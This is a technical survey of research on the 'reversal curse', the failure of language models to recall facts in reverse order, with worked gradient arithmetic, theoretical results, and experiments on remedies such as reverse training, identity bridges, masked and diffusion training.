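On WikiProfile, thinking narrowed the gap between direct and reverse questions for nine of the 13 models and widened it for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three smallest Gemma models. The Gemma models were not specifically trained to think, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. This prompting made the three larger Gemma models more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight tries, but less likely to answer correctly nearly every time. Reliable recall may therefore require training in thinking, although the model families also differ in size and training data.

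Even models with that training may not use it well for recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Ma and Hewitt found that telling a model to think step by step improved its recall slightly but did not help with mathematics. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, recall improved by 1.1 percentage points on one set of questions and 1.3 on another. They take this to mean that models do not, by default, reason as well as they can on recall questions, and they show that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

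None of these methods guarantees an answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that reasoning helps a model work with evidence it already has, but does not ensure that a reverse question will retrieve a fact learned in the forward direction.

### Text that leads back to an earlier passage

A model can sometimes get from a later item to an earlier one by continuing forward, because the training text returns to its start. In *RECALL*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025) call this a self-referencing causal cycle, and they call the repeated words that close the loop cycle tokens.

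A model can sometimes get from a later item back to an earlier one using only forward steps. One demonstration used a two-layer model trained on 100 short sequences of numbers, such as 79, 155, 264, 79. This sequence has no direct step from 264 to 155, but 79 follows 264 at the end and 155 follows 79 at the start, so a model can go from 264 to 79 and then to 155. The trained model did this with 100% accuracy, without reversing a link, because the training data contained both steps in the forward direction.

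The method still worked when the researchers put other numbers between 264 and the repeated 79, and when the two parts of the path came from separate training sequences. If the repeated number had several possible continuations, the model divided its probability among them, so with three continuations it picked the right one about a third of the time.

Cycles fail when the training data has taught the model a different continuation. In one test, the researchers trained a model on the sequences 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 4, where each digit stands for a different token. To get from 3 back to 2, the model had to go through 1. But after 3 and 1 it always produced 4, because it had learned that exact sequence.

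Famous texts often contain natural cycles, in which the same words recur. The words "Star-Spangled Banner" appear 73 times in the Wikipedia article on the United States national anthem, in both the lyrics and the discussion of them. But models do not use such cycles automatically. GPT-4 could name the line after "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", but gave the wrong line when asked for the one before it. Llama 3, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also struggled with preceding lines, even when researchers told them to reason step by step.

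The researchers then split the task into two steps. They asked the model for the lines surrounding the given line, then told it to find the preceding line in its own output. This worked with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B for every text they tried, from a collection of about 50 well-known poems, speeches and nursery rhymes. The second step is easy because the answer is already in the prompt.

It is less clear that cycles explain the first step, because a line from a famous song may be enough for a model to identify the song and recite it from the beginning. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that tracing a model's recall to particular repeated words would require further work on its internals, which is difficult when the training data is not public. The texts are also short and very well known, so the method may work less well for obscure ones.

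Cycles could help explain why models do much better on reverse questions about Wikipedia facts than about invented facts stated in single sentences. An article that says Oasis first played at the Boardwalk usually mentions Oasis again soon afterwards, so the model gets some practice in predicting "Oasis" after "the Boardwalk". But this practice may not be enough, since repeating the name after each attribute did not help in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

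## Why a one-layer model trained on A to B learns nothing about B to A

A single training step in a model with only 16 weights is enough to show how reverse recall can fail. The arithmetic is short, whereas nobody can follow every weight of a large model through training.

### One training step by hand

The model has a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D. It reads one token and predicts the next from a table of scores, W, with a row for each input token and a column for each possible next token. To predict what follows A, it applies softmax to the four scores in row A, which means raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. All the scores start at zero, so the model initially gives every token a probability of 0.25.

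The training data is the single pair A, B, so the loss is −ln p(B|A), which starts at 1.39 nats. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving each score against its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that score rises. For a score in row A, the gradient is the token's current probability, minus 1 if that token is the correct answer. That gives −0.75 for B and 0.25 for each of the others. With a learning rate of 1, one step produces this table:

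| Input | Output A | Output B | Output C | Output D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new p(B|A) is e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25), or about 0.475. A second step raises it to about 0.65, and with more steps it approaches 1. But p(A|B) stays at exactly 0.25 however long training lasts, because it depends only on the scores in row B. Those scores don't appear in the loss, so their gradient is always zero.

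The table holds some evidence about the reverse direction. In column B, the highest score is now in row A. If the four inputs are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.475 / (0.475 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39 that a B came after an A. The model can't use this evidence because it reads only row B when its input is B.

A model that reasons before answering could read the column indirectly by checking candidates one at a time, as with the Manchester bands and the Boardwalk, because each check reads the column's entry in one row.

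### The general result

Zhu, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024), proved that the same thing happens in two more general models. In their bilinear model, each token is a vector of d numbers, and the score of y after x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix. If each vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, Θ is the table of scores from the example.

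The researchers instead used random vectors, which are nearly at right angles to each other when d is large. A training step on the pair (x, y) adds a multiple of x(y − ȳ)ᵀ to Θ, where ȳ is the average of the token vectors weighted by their predicted probabilities. The reverse score yᵀΘx therefore changes in proportion to yᵀx, which is close to zero because x and y are nearly at right angles.

Their training data includes many pairs in both orders, such as authors and their books, and one pair in a single order. The theorem shows that the bilinear model does not infer from the other pairs that this one is reversible too. If L is the training loss and L_rev the loss on the missing reverse pair, then at every time t, with high probability,

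L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε,

where ε can be as small as one likes if d is large enough. With ε = 0.01, training that cuts L to a thousandth of its starting value leaves L_rev at 93% or more of its own. The proof assumes that the weights start out small and random, or that they come from earlier training but still give these pairs between half and twice the probability of a blind guess.

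The other model is a one-layer transformer. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, use attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. The sentences have the form "A → B" or "B ← A", where the arrows stand for inverse relations such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of". Zhu and colleagues assume that the weights start at zero, that training uses one sentence at a time, and that the arrow does not attend to itself.

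That last assumption greatly simplifies the problem. The arrow can attend only to the entity before it, so the prediction depends on a single row of a matrix, as in the four-token example. During training, the probability of the correct answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never rises above 1/M in the untrained direction, where M is the vocabulary size. The same analysis covers some two-step inferences, since training on A → B and B → C does not raise the direct score from A to C.

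Under these assumptions, however, the model's prediction does not depend on which arrow is in the input. Each entity also has its own row, so nothing the model learns about one pair can affect another. No number of examples could teach such a model that → reverses ←, so the theorem proves that the reversal curse occurs in a model that cannot avoid it.

To see whether a deeper model might avoid this failure, Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one order. The model learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess when tested on the 60 pairs in the order it hadn't seen. The result was the same with 12 or 48 layers, with vocabularies of 20 to 2,000 tokens, and with names of up to three tokens.

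The researchers also gave the trained model a single entity and measured the score of that entity's partner. The scores were high in every direction the model had trained on and close to zero in the others. These scores are outputs of all 24 layers, so they measure the failure again and do not show which weights cause it, though the researchers describe the result as an asymmetry in the weights.

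### Why the form of the weights matters

An attention layer has a value matrix, which extracts information from each earlier token, and an output matrix, which turns the result into the layer's output. Only their product affects the predictions, so theorists often merge the two into one matrix, as Zhu and colleagues did. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that this shortcut can change what a model learns. Merged and separate matrices can represent the same predictions, but when many solutions fit the data, gradient descent finds a different one in each case.

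The test used an abstract version of facts about where people live and which language they speak. There were 80 people in 20 places, four to a place, and the training data gave everyone's place but only one person's language for each place. Both models fitted the training data, but only the model with separate matrices correctly predicted the languages of the other three people in each place.

With a merged matrix, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Every nonzero entry adds to this norm, so entries that the training data does not require stay at zero. With separate matrices, gradient descent tends towards a small nuclear norm for their product. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along each of its main directions.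 A matrix whose rows repeat a few patterns has a low nuclear norm for its size, so filling an entry that the data does not require can lower the norm if it completes a pattern.

This kind of generalization can also produce false inferences. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models with seven to nine billion parameters each. The models learned arbitrary associations, such as one between people's professions and colours, and applied them to new people.

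*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the failure Zhu and colleagues proved does not come from merging the matrices. It might have, if separate matrices can fill in facts that a merged matrix leaves blank. The paper's one-layer transformer keeps the matrices separate and trains on at least two forward facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". The entries of the product matrix fall into four blocks, according to whether the input and the output are wives or husbands. The forward facts fill the block from wives to husbands. The paper proves that the block from husbands to wives is zero in the solution training tends towards, so a model asked for Bob's wife scores Alice no higher than any other wife.

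### How identity statements fill the reverse block

The paper's remedy is to add statements that map each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". Ma and colleagues call these an identity bridge. The statements contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which solution has the smallest nuclear norm.

A small calculation shows why. For one couple, let l be the weight from Alice to Bob and g the weight from Bob to Alice. Let f and m be the weights from Alice to herself and from Bob to himself. The part of the nuclear norm that belongs to this couple is

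√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|).

The forward fact requires l to be at least 1. The identity statements require the same of f and m. Setting each required weight to 1 gives these norms:

| Training data | Norm with g = 0 | Norm with g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward fact only | 1 | 2 |
| Forward fact and identity statements | √5, or 2.24 | 2 |

When the model trains on the forward fact alone, the norm is 1 + \|g\|, so the best solution leaves the reverse weight at zero. When the identity statements are added, the reverse weight makes the rows for Alice and Bob identical, which lowers the norm. This calculation leaves out terms that all the couples share, but Ma and colleagues prove that in the full problem the reverse weight is positive and the correct reverse answer gets the highest score.

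When all four weights are 1, the input "Bob" favours "Alice" and "Bob" equally, so the relation has to break the tie. The theorem assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact negative of "husband". Training on the forward facts makes "husband" favour the husbands' names, so "wife" automatically favours the wives' names. The stated justification for this assumption is the well-known finding that relations between words often correspond to directions in the space of word vectors. The assumption is reasonable for husbands and wives, but it is less clear what the opposite of "is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" would be.

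The proof also fixes the attention so that the entity and the relation always get equal weight, and it assumes the norm problem has only one solution. In an experiment with ten pairs, the trained weights matched both theorems.

### The recipe in a pretrained model

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a model with one billion parameters, on 100 randomly matched couples. With the forward facts alone, it answered none of the reverse questions. Adding the plain identity statements did not help. They had to reword Alice's statement so that it described her through her husband. Their best recipe gave the model the following for each couple, in the form of questions and answers:

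- the name of Alice's husband is Bob (six times)
- the wife of Alice's husband is Alice (once)
- the name of Bob is Bob (once)

The rewording gives the problem the same form as the example of places and languages. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both have the name Bob, and the model also learns that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice. It can then predict that Bob's wife is Alice too, just as it would predict that two people who live in the same place speak the same language.

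Reverse accuracy rose from zero to about 50%, and a test with parents and children gave a similar result. Accuracy fell as the names got longer, from close to 100% when they were one-token numbers to about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. One obstacle is that the model can also learn to copy the name in the question. After training on the fact that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, it may answer that Bob's wife is Bob.

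Tests of weight decay give the theory some support. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every training step and tends to reduce the nuclear norm. Reverse accuracy was 12% with a weight decay of 0.15, rose to 55% at 0.30 and fell to 33% at 0.45.

No training statement gives Alice as the answer to a question that names Bob, so the model infers something that was never stated directly. But whoever writes the statements must know that "wife" is the reverse of "husband", and could simply have written that Bob's wife is Alice. The recipe is therefore more useful as a test of the theory than as a practical remedy. The result also fits the finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues that a model can recall an item in reverse only if that item was a prediction target, since the reworded statement makes "Alice" a target.

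### Reversal as a binding problem

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, offer a rival explanation. They conjecture that transformers fail at reversal because they don't form one stable concept for each entity. They relate this failure to the binding problem, a long-standing question in neuroscience and AI about how a brain or network combines information from different places into a single concept.

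The first experiment removed names. Each entity and relation was a single symbol with its own vector, and the facts used six pairs of inverse relations. The models trained on both directions of each fact about one group of entities, and on one randomly chosen direction of each fact about another group. The test covered the missing directions.

Ordinary transformers did well. The researchers measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank in the model's predictions, so a perfect model scores 1. Models with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98, with 2,500 to 100,000 entities in the first group. Even the one-layer models scored between 0.82 and 0.96. These scores slightly overstate performance because the researchers reported each model's best test score during training.

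Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Standard next-token training now gave 0.0% accuracy on the missing directions at every depth they tried. They suggest two causes, which they call inconsistency and entanglement.

Inconsistency means a model represents an entity differently as an input and as an output. When a model reads "Tom Smith", its lower layers combine the two tokens into a representation of the person. When it is about to produce "Tom Smith", a representation of him forms in its upper layers. Nothing in the architecture forces the two representations to match, so what the model learns about Tom Smith as an answer may not help when his name is in the question.

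Entanglement means that learning about one entity disturbs the representations of others. Suppose that a layer represents entities a and b through hidden activations α and β, and that one training step involves both. Let G_a and G_b be the changes that would most directly reduce the loss for each. With learning rate η, the actual change to a is

Δa = η(‖α‖² G_a + (α·β) G_b).

If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1. The change to a is two parts the change a needs and one part the change b needs. People with similar names tend to have overlapping activations, so new information about one can distort the model's representation of the other.

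### The joint-embedding model

To test the first cause, Wang and Sun built a model that has to use the same representation in both roles. They based it on the joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design by Yann LeCun in which a model predicts an abstract representation of the missing part instead of the raw data. A recognition module turns each name into a vector. A semantic module takes the vectors for the first entity and the relation and predicts the vector for the second entity. Training pushes the predicted vector closer to the recognition module's vector for the correct entity than to its vectors for other entities in the same batch.

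This model learned to reverse facts about named entities, but deeper versions scored lower. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, averaged over three training runs.

| Recognition layers | Same number of semantic layers | Three times as many | Six times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.594 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.565 | 0.402 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.371 | 0.230 |

Wang and Sun attribute the decline to entanglement, which they expect to build up from layer to layer. Greater overlap between names also lowered scores. When each name token belonged to 20 entities instead of 10, some deeper models' scores fell almost to zero.

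Making the layers wider helped only a little. Replacing the recognition module with a memory layer helped much more. This very wide layer, in which only a few units are active at a time, effectively gives each name its own vector, so different entities no longer interfere with each other. The wider recognition module had almost the same number of parameters as the memory layer, so extra capacity does not explain the benefit.

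Adding a memory layer to a standard next-token predictor did not enable it to reverse facts. Wang and Sun conclude that inconsistency is the main obstacle and that entanglement matters once a model has overcome it. But the joint-embedding model changes both the training objective and the representations, so its success does not prove that inconsistency caused the original failure.

The model also depends on its designers knowing where entities are represented, and the memory layer assumes that each name belongs to exactly one entity. The paper acknowledges both limits. The model picks an entity by comparing vectors and does not write text, so it cannot replace a language model.

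### Whether the two accounts compete

The asymmetry of the weights and the inconsistency of the representations are largely the same fact described at different levels. In the four-token table, row B represents B as an input, and column B represents it as an output. Training on A to B changes one entry in column B and nothing in row B, and no weight links the row to the column. Wang and Sun describe the same separation in a deep network, where an entity's representations as input and output are patterns of activation in different layers.

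Zhu and colleagues assume that different tokens have almost no overlap, so interference plays no part in their proof. The reverse score does not change because the vectors for A and B are too separate for an update to one to affect the other. Wang and Sun claim that a deep model also fails because of entanglement, meaning that its representations of entities with similar names overlap too much.

The accounts seem to conflict on whether examples of other reversed pairs can help. Such examples had no effect on the 24-layer model that Zhu and colleagues trained, but in Wang and Sun's experiment without names, even a one-layer model learned from them to reverse facts. Among other differences between the experiments, Zhu and colleagues used 200 pairs and fewer than 20,000 training updates, while Wang and Sun used thousands of entities and three million updates.

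The data also differed in a way consistent with the table. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, each entity belonged to only one pair, so each entity in the 60 test pairs appeared only as an input or only as an output. With six relations and random directions, most of Wang and Sun's test entities probably appeared in both roles. Neither paper tests which of these differences matters.

Another experiment with entities in both roles shows that a standard next-token predictor can sometimes learn to reverse facts about named people. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the data included everyone's sons, daughters and spouses but left out their fathers and mothers. All 27 models memorized the training data. With a weight decay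 below 1, they did poorly on the missing facts. With higher weight decay, some models still failed while others answered almost perfectly.

In a model that passed the reversal test, Kim and colleagues could fit a matrix M for each relation so that sᵀMo was high when the entities s and o stood in that relation. In some middle layers, this worked for over 95% of the facts they tested. Swapping the rows and columns of the "husband" matrix gave a matrix that worked for "wife", so the model's representations supported both directions. In a model that failed the test, the fit was often close to chance. When they edited the weights to give a woman a new husband, the reverse fact usually changed too in models that passed, but almost never in models that failed.

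This result conflicts with any claim that standard transformers cannot reverse facts about named entities. It may not conflict with Wang and Sun's measurements, because they used a weight decay of 0.25. The models that Kim and colleagues trained at such low values also failed, though the same value can have different effects in different training setups. The family test was also easier in some respects. Relatives shared a middle name and a surname, so the model only had to work out the first name, and it could sometimes do that by combining two other facts.

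None of this work establishes why large language models fail at backward inference. The proofs cover one-layer models with simplified attention and one-token names. Kim and colleagues trained only on clean, artificial data, and they leave open whether large pretrained models contain the same structure. Wang and Sun offer their explanation as a conjecture, based on small models trained with invented names.

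A model's ability to reverse a fact does not show that it has formed a single concept of that fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined models that learned to reverse facts through masked training, in which the model fills in hidden tokens. They found little evidence that one representation served both directions. The models seemed to store the forward and reverse versions as separate entries.

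## Models trained to predict both ends of a fact

A next-token predictor trained on "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" never has to predict the composer's name from the title. The identity bridge got around this by adding a reworded statement with that name as its answer. Other methods more directly turn the sentence itself into a training example in which the model must predict the composer from the title. The table treats "Uriah" and "Hawthorne" as one token each.

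| Method | Training example | What the model must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse training | "*Abyssal Melodies* composed Uriah Hawthorne" | the name, at the end |
| Added inferences | "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" | the name, at the end |
| Belief State Transformer | an empty beginning and the ending "composed *Abyssal Melodies*" | "Uriah" as the first token, "Hawthorne" as the token before the ending |
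| Masked and diffusion training | "___ composed *Abyssal Melodies*" | the name, in the blank |
| Masked fine-tuning | "___ composed *Abyssal Melodies*", followed by the full sentence | the name, at the start of the full sentence |

### Reversed text with the names intact

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models from left to right on every text twice, once in normal order and once reversed. They compare the reversed text to a second language, from which the model can transfer knowledge to the first.

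When the training text is reversed, the words inside a name have to keep their order, because otherwise the model practises producing "Hawthorne Uriah". In one test, the researchers paired invented entities and trained a model on all the forward statements and half of the backward ones. Standard training gave 0% accuracy on the remaining backward statements. Reversing the text word by word gave 95.8% for two-word names, but only 16.9% for three-word names and 2.0% for five-word names. Reversing the text while keeping names intact gave 100% at every name length.

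Keeping names intact requires a separate program to find them. A version that doesn't need this program cuts the text into random chunks and reverses the order of the chunks, but not of the words inside them. It worked just as well if the chunks could be as long as the names.

The same principle explains the results on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. For name-first facts, where the reverse question asks for a name, a 7-billion-parameter model's reverse accuracy rose from 0% to 89.7% with intact names and to 99.0% with random chunks. For description-first facts, the reverse question asks for a description. Keeping names intact raised accuracy only to 6.0%, from 4.0% with standard training, because the program still scrambled the descriptions. Accuracy reached 70.0% with random chunks of up to 25 tokens, which could contain a whole description.

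The text before the name also matters. The researchers reversed Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies so that each person's name came after all six attributes. The trained model gave the full name 99.0% of the time from all six attributes and 87.8% of the time from three, but never from the birth date alone. It had been trained to predict the name only from many attributes together.

Reversed text can also mislead a model, since "*Abyssal Melodies* composed Uriah Hawthorne" looks like a false statement in normal order. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with one-way relations between three entities. A model trained on reversed text without markers got the direction of the relation wrong 44% of the time. With markers around the reversed text, it answered every question correctly.

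The main drawback of reverse training is that it doubles the number of tokens the model trains on. Finding names is also slow, so when Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model, they kept names intact in only 5% of the reversed text. Given a celebrity's parent, this model named the celebrity at least once in ten tries in 10.4% of cases, compared with 3.9% for a standard model trained with the same compute. But the standard model, which had trained on twice as much distinct text, averaged 49.4% on ordinary benchmarks, against 47.6% for the reverse-trained one. Reverse training therefore makes most sense when text is scarcer than computing power.

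### Inferences added to the training data

Another option is to have a language model write the reversed facts in ordinary English. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) put each training sentence in a prompt and asked a model what follows from it. One of the solved examples in the prompt starts with "trillips are taller than zax" and includes the inference that zax are shorter than trillips. The researchers then added the model's answers to the training data. Models can easily reverse a fact in the prompt, so this method uses that ability to make up for their failure to reverse facts learned in training.

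They tested the method by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrity facts. For each description, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct name and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. With the added inferences, the model's score was nearly perfect, about the same as that of a model with the whole dataset in its prompt.

Ordinary fine-tuning scored close to zero, which is much worse than guessing. Part of the training data stated facts about other celebrities in both orders, so the model was trained to produce those celebrities' names. It chose them over the correct name, whatever the description. The model had learned which names to produce, but if it had seen a fact only in name-first order, it had not learned to match the description to the name.

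The same study found an exception to the reversal curse. When the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge, ordinary fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on reversals. A model trained on "birds include eagles" might also have been trained on "eagles have wings", which would give it another way to connect eagles with birds.

Writing the inferences takes extra computation before training. One version of the method also looks for conclusions that combine several documents, so the model must reread the rest of the dataset for each document. A deeper problem is that someone has to decide in advance which kinds of inference to add. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) points out that a text can answer many questions besides the one a model trains on. For example, "Plato taught Aristotle" answers who taught Aristotle, but it could also serve as a step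 in a longer argument or answer a question in another language.

The paper takes its title from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they were hungry later, they went straight to the food. In the paper, "latent" describes information that is in the training data but irrelevant to the training task, whether or not the model has learned it.

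The paper's alternative is to keep the training texts and add a relevant one to the prompt for each question. This improved reversal and several other kinds of generalization without anyone having to predict the questions. However, the researchers always gave the model a relevant text, whereas a real system would have to find one. Retrieval also adds work to every question and leaves the reverse link missing from the weights.

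### A second encoder that reads backward

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, joined a transformer that reads the beginning of a text from left to right with another that reads the ending from right to left. The model combines their outputs to predict the token after the beginning and the token before the ending. It trains on every pairing of a beginning with a later ending.

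The published tests concern planning and story writing, not recall of facts. In one, several paths lead away from a starting point, and the model must write the path to a given goal. A forward-trained model soon learns that each point after the first step has only one successor. It then follows an arbitrary path and reaches the goal only as often as it would by chance. The Belief State Transformer solved all three versions of the problem. When the researchers removed either the backward encoder or the previous-token target, it did no better than the forward-trained model.

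The name comes from a theorem about an ideal version of the model. This ideal model could take only the forward encoder's output for the beginning of a text and generate the rest backward from the last token. That output must therefore contain all the information the beginning gives about the rest. Hu and colleagues call such a summary a belief state, a term also used more narrowly for probabilities over the hidden states of a known process.

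This design may not help with reverse recall. When the trained model writes text, it gives the backward encoder an empty ending and relies on the forward encoder. The forward encoder would therefore process a question about *Abyssal Melodies*, even though in training the backward encoder read the title and helped to predict the name. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the knowledge carries over to the forward encoder.

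In the talk *Belief state transformers* (2025), Langford, one of the designers, described the extra computation as a constant factor, but the factor can be large. On a collection of children's stories, the original version trained about 15 times more slowly than a GPT-style model. A reduced version, with one shared encoder and only 2% of the pairings, was about four times slower than the GPT-style model. It matched the GPT-style model's next-token loss, but its previous-token loss rose from 1.11 to 1.27.

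### Hidden tokens in any order

Masked language modelling replaces some tokens with blanks and trains the model to fill them in. The model can use the text on both sides of a blank, so it can learn from a single sentence to predict either end of a fact from the other.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, compared next-token prediction with blank filling by fine-tuning the same two GLM models, which support both, on the invented celebrity facts. With next-token prediction, both models scored 0% in reverse. With blank filling, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 88% and the 10-billion-parameter model scored 74%. Only the training method differed, so this is strong evidence that next-token prediction causes the failure. The researchers also adapted Llama models to a form of blank filling, which raised their reverse accuracy from zero to about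 70%.

The share of hidden tokens matters too. When Kitouni and colleagues hid a fixed share of the tokens in their artificial key–value pairs, the model answered only 21% of forward questions and 22% of backward ones. When they drew a new share between 0 and 100% for each example, it answered all of them. One reason is that a low fixed rate rarely hides a whole name. If a model hides each token with probability 0.15, it hides all of a three-token name only 0.15³ of the time, or about once in 300 readings. If the rate r varies evenly between 0 and 1, the average of r³ is 1/4. (High rates also hide much of the description, so not all of these examples are useful.)

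Training with a random rate amounts to predicting the tokens in a random order, each from the ones already revealed. For a text of D tokens and a random order σ, the loss is

L = −E_σ Σ log p(x_σ(t) | x_σ(1), …, x_σ(t−1)),

where E_σ is the average over all orders and the sum runs over t from 1 to D. The chain rule holds for every order, and this loss trains the model on all of them, while next-token prediction trains it on one.

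A model trained on so many prediction orders gets less training on each. On a set of invented biographies, random-rate masking raised accuracy at naming the person with a given birth date from 0% to 68%. But backward accuracy was still improving after many times the number of passes through the data that forward accuracy took to reach 100%.

Masked diffusion models are trained this way, and they write text by starting with blanks and filling them in over several steps. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes models of this type with up to 100 billion parameters. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* tested whether such models resist the reversal curse by fine-tuning two masked diffusion models and three next-token predictors on facts in one order only. The table shows the results on T-REx, a dataset of entities, relations and descriptions.

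| Model | Type | Trained order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next-token | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Next-token | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Next-token | 100.0% | 0.0% |

On facts about parents and children, the diffusion models scored between 44% and 54% in reverse, while the best next-token predictor scored 15.9%. Dream began as a next-token predictor, which might explain its lower score on T-REx. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* also found that a diffusion model avoided the drop on reversed questions about artificial families.

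Diffusion models need more training than next-token predictors, and earlier work estimated that they need 16 times as much compute. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues that this estimate confuses compute with data. It found that next-token predictors do better when compute is low, but diffusion models overtake them when text is limited and there is enough compute to train on it repeatedly. Diffusion models kept benefiting from repeated text for up to 100 passes, compared with about four for next-token predictors. Diffusion training is also inefficient because its loss covers only the hidden tokens. *LLaDA2.0* reduces this inefficiency in fine-tuning by using pairs of complementary masks, which doubles the use it makes of each example.

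### A masked copy before the original

Masked fine-tuning also gives an ordinary next-token predictor some training in predicting the start of a fact from its end. Coda-Forno and colleagues took the method from a 2025 paper by Xu Pan and colleagues. Each training example contains a sentence with blanks, a separator, and then the full sentence, and the loss covers only the full sentence. When the model predicts "Uriah Hawthorne" at the start of the full sentence, "composed *Abyssal Melodies*" has already appeared in the masked copy. The model still processes text from left to right, and the test questions contain no blanks.

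The masked copy roughly doubles the length of each example. *Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction* (2025) uses a related method that also doubles the length of examples in fine-tuning, and reports better results than next-token prediction in half the training time. But that comparison did not test reversal, so it doesn't show how much training a model needs to learn facts backward.

### When the first item is never hidden

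Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry compared masked language modelling with masked fine-tuning and examined what the models had learned. They write a fact as A > B, where A is the source and B the target, and its reverse as B < A. The models saw many facts in both orders, which taught them that the relations were reversible. In training, the test facts appeared only as A > B. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero on the reverses of these facts.

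The simple reversals used 1,000 abstract entities and 20 relations that each had an inverse. The nonsense facts were comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the celebrity facts came from Berglund and colleagues.

| Facts | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
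| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The table doesn't show which method is better, because the models and masking rates differed. For the nonsense and celebrity facts, the researchers used BERT-Large (340 million parameters) for masked language modelling and Gemma 3 (4 billion) for masked fine-tuning. On the simple reversals, where they trained small models from scratch, the two methods scored almost the same.

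The last column shows the clearest result, from training that could hide the relation or the target but never the source. Reverse accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets, although the models still saw the source and target together in every example. In masked fine-tuning, the loss still covers the source because the full sentence begins with it, but the masked copy now shows the source too, so the model only has to copy it. The biographies that repeated each person's name probably failed for the same reason.

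On the simple reversals, masked fine-tuning had some success as long as it hid the source some of the time. Masked language modelling, however, succeeded reliably only if it hid both the source and the target.

The same failure can happen in the forward direction. The researchers trained a masked model that never had to predict the target, B. It scored zero when asked to complete A > B, even though B had been visible at every training step. They note that chat models often train only on answers, not on the prompts before them. Such a model might use information from a prompt without learning to produce it later.

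The successful models learned to produce A after B only when the relation called for it. To check that they had not merely learned that A and B belong together, the researchers gave them B with the wrong relation, as in "glon are more dangerous than ___". A model with only a loose association would answer "femp", but none of the models they tested ever did.

### Two entries or one shared fact

A model that answers in both directions might store one fact that it can read either way, or it might store two. To find out which, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared activations from the model's MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that may store facts. They recorded one vector just before the model answered the forward question and another just before it answered the reverse question. They then measured the cosine distance between the vectors, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.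 This distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

If a model used one shared fact to answer both the forward and reverse questions, their vectors should be closer together than those of unrelated facts. Averaged over 20 facts, the forward and reverse vectors were far apart under both training methods. With masked language modelling, they were about as far apart as the vectors of unrelated facts.

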